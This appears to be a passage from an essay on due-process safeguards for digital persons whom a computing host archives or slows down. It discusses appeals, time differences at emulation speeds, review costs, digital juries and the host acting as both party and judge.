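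People have already considered this question in mock trials. *Charlie Fairfax v. BINA48*, a document from a 2006 mock trial, describes an earlier one in which a lawyer represented BINA48, an imaginary intelligent computer, against its maker. In that 2003 case, the mock judge refused to grant BINA48 an injunction but put the ruling on hold until it could appeal. The judge did not have to believe that BINA48 was a person to do this, because an appeal would be worthless once the ruling had taken effect.

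A host that cannot keep appellants at full speed could run them very slowly. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that halving an emulated person's speed roughly halves the cost of running them, until memory makes up most of the cost. At a hundredth of full speed, 250 residents would need only 2.5 units, and the other 1,000 could run at 99.75 percent of full speed. If each resident needs 0.1 unit at any speed, as in the earlier example, the other 1,000 could still run at about 97 percent.

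A resident at that speed would experience less than four days a year, which is a severe loss. But they could still read a notice, instruct an agent and run at full speed for the hearing. This is a strong argument against archiving in general, because slowing a resident gives the host back nearly all the computing power and leaves the resident able to object.

If the host has to stop a resident at once, for example because they are attacking other residents, the resident's agent has to bring the appeal. Human courts already let people act for those who cannot, and the European court requires that a legal representative be able to sue on behalf of a child. It also criticized a system that let election candidates challenge a result only through a small group of officials and bodies. A resident should therefore have an agent they choose themselves, in addition to any complaints office the host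 runs.

The host can also wake an archived resident for the hearing. Hanson's chapter points out that the law can consult archived people directly about their wishes, which it can't do with the dead. Running the resident at full speed for two days would use less than 0.1% of the computing power that the host saves by archiving them for ten years. After the hearing, the host would have to save the new state, because going back to the old file would erase the resident's memory of the hearing.

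### Review and restart

The guaranteed restart should happen automatically unless the host proves at a periodic review that it still has a good reason for delay. Otherwise, the host could keep a resident archived by losing the papers or missing the deadline. If the resident was archived because of a shortage, the host would have to show that the shortage continues and that it is not yet someone else's turn in storage.

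Alexander and Simon suggest requiring the government to spend a certain amount each year on research and solutions for suspended AI persons. A crowded host could have a similar duty to buy new computers with part of what it saves by archiving residents.

A restart should not end the case. The European court criticised a Swiss remedy that was open only to people still affected by an official measure, which left a man unable to complain about a house search once it was over. Under a similar rule, a host could avoid a ruling by restarting a resident the day before the hearing. The resident should still be able to have the archiving decision overturned and claim the lost time, especially if the host might archive them again for the same reason.

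### An 82-year appeal

Hanson expects emulated people to typically run at about 1,000 times human speed. At that speed, a 30-day appeal in a human court would last 30,000 days, or about 82 years, for the resident. How bad this is depends on what happens to the resident during the appeal.

| Who hears the appeal, and what the resident does meanwhile | Time outside | Time for the resident | Time for the resident's fast friends |
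|---|---|---|---|
| Human judge, resident runs at 1,000 times human speed | 30 days | 82 years | 82 years |
| Human judge, resident runs at human speed | 30 days | 30 days | 82 years |
| Human judge, resident in the archive | 30 days | None | 82 years |
| Digital judge at 1,000 times human speed | 43 minutes | 30 days | 30 days |

In the first row, the resident spends a lifetime worrying but otherwise loses nothing. They might appeal just to get another 82 years, and the host would have to supply 1,000 times as much computing power as a human-speed resident needs throughout the case. The compromise of running the resident at human speed does nearly as much damage as archiving them, because they would come back from a one-month case to find that everyone they knew had lived another 82 years.

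The compromise is much better for a resident whose friends and work are outside the computer, because that resident loses nothing by living at human speed. It would also work if all the residents slowed down together, though few would agree to that for one appeal.

The European Court of Human Rights found Latvia's remedy inadequate for a man who spent fifteen days in prison, because the responsible authority had fifteen or thirty days to answer a complaint and he could have served his whole sentence before it replied. By the same reasoning, a human court is too slow for anyone who runs at 1,000 times its speed, unless the decision to archive them stays on hold until the court rules.

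That leaves a fast judge for the first appeal, either an AI system or a digital person. Humans could still hear a second appeal while the resident keeps running normally, if the host accepts that its decision may not take effect for decades of residents' time.

### Ten million cases a year

The number of digital residents may be a less serious obstacle to reviewing archiving cases than it looks. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* suggests there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with a plausible range from millions to tens of billions. It counts systems that seem to have minds, whether or not they do, so the number of persons might be much lower. Even with 100 billion residents, a deliberately high figure, one archiving case a year for every 10,000 residents would make 10 million cases. If each reviewer handled 500 cases a year, that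 would take 20,000 reviewers. At $2,500 a case, it would cost $25 billion a year, or 25 cents per resident.

The cost of review becomes unmanageable only if cases are much more common. If the host wanted to archive one resident in five, there would be 20 billion cases, which would require 40 million reviewers and cost $50 trillion. A host would have that many cases only if it were using individual judgments to solve a general shortage.

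Speed can cause the same growth in the number of cases. If residents run at 1,000 times human speed and produce one case per 10,000 residents in each year they experience, they will produce 10 billion cases per calendar year. Reviewing those cases would require 20 million people, so humans could hardly make the first decision for fast residents.

Humans could still rehear a random sample of cases, and the sample would not have to grow with the number of cases. If 20 percent of the decisions are wrong, an audit of 1,000 random cases will usually estimate the error rate at between 17.5 and 22.5 percent, whether there are 200,000 cases or 10 billion. Two reviewers could complete the audit in a year.

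If one case in 10,000 involves an unusual kind of AI person, though, the sample has about a 90 percent chance of including none, so the auditors would have to deliberately pick extra cases from such groups.

A ban on irreversible decisions by machines would limit the damage in the meantime. A machine could slow residents or pause them briefly, but could not delete anyone. The ban should also cover long periods in the archive, and its time limits have to account for how fast residents run. A one-day pause is trivial among residents who run at human speed, but a resident whose friends run 1,000 times faster would miss almost three years of their friends' lives.

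### A jury of digital peers

Alexander and Simon quote the 1297 version of Magna Carta, the English charter of 1215, which promised that no free man would lose his liberty except by "lawful judgement of his peers or by the law of the land". Digital residents could also have juries of their peers. The jurors would run at the same speed as the appellant, the pool of jurors would grow with the number of residents, and they would know what it is like to depend on a host.

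Jurors from the same host would, like a resident judge, gain from a refusal, but how much depends on the size of the world. With 1,000 units, each juror loses almost nine hours of experience a year when one person is restored to a full host. With a million residents and 800,000 units, each loses about 40 seconds a year. The direct conflict of interest therefore nearly disappears in a large world, but jurors might still worry about what would happen if every jury were generous. Jurors from a different host would have nothing to gain either way.

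Copying could also make juries less impartial. Hanson expects the copies of one original human to form a "clan" whose members trust each other more than identical twins do. A few clans might do most of the work and discriminate against smaller ones. If one clan made up 30 percent of the population, an average jury of twelve would include three or four of its members, who would probably all vote the same way. *Rules* warns that legal systems may have to work harder to keep such coalitions out of legal decisions. A court could allow only one juror from each clan and none from the appellant's.

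Hanson's chapter suggests comparing copies of the same person to find unconscious biases, which a court could do with digital jurors but not with human ones. It could give two copies of a juror identical files, except that one describes the appellant as an uploaded human and the other as an AI with no human original. But each test would create an extra person, so a court could not do it casually.

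It is also unclear who counts as a peer. A jury of uploaded humans might understand grief but not why an AI person had been silent for 90 days. A mixed jury would at least include someone who could explain the silence to the others.

### When the host is party and judge

None of these procedures will work if the host controls all of them. The host may write the 90-day rule, keep the logs, choose the overseer, pay the reviewers and store the only copy of the file. It also saves money whenever a resident loses. Under the welfare ruling, even helping to make a decision disqualified an official from reviewing it.

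Alexander and Simon would have a government run their procedure, perhaps through a special agency, with experts reviewing it and courts able to hear challenges. A private host is not neutral in the same way, so at a minimum, someone other than the host would have to appoint and pay the reviewers and keep a second set of logs that the host could not edit.

Residents could write the rules themselves, but elections are difficult when a host can copy voters. Shulman and Bostrom point out that software can reproduce quickly wherever there is hardware for it, so a host could win a vote by copying a resident who agreed with it. Hanson thinks one vote per person would work badly and that votes weighted by how fast each resident runs might be feasible. But that would give the most votes to those who already have the most computing power, and none to archived residents. A majority could archive its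 opponents and then win every later vote. To prevent this, archived residents would need to keep their votes and have their agents cast them.

Even a fair election could produce an unfair rule. A majority of 1,000 residents could vote to archive the other 250 so that each of the 1,000 would get ten full years instead of eight. They would be less likely to vote for this if they had to choose the rule before anyone knew whom it would affect, or if the host's founding terms guaranteed each resident a minimum share that no vote could remove.

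The last difficulty is physically enforcing the tribunal's orders. The European court holds that a right to a remedy includes having the authorities enforce it, but if the host ignores an order to restart a resident, the tribunal can do nothing unless an independent archive can run its own copy. The host could also pay a deposit for each resident, large enough to cover several years of running time, and lose it if it disobeyed. An ordinary court would still have to be willing to send officers to the data centre, and the host's terms would have to allow them entry.
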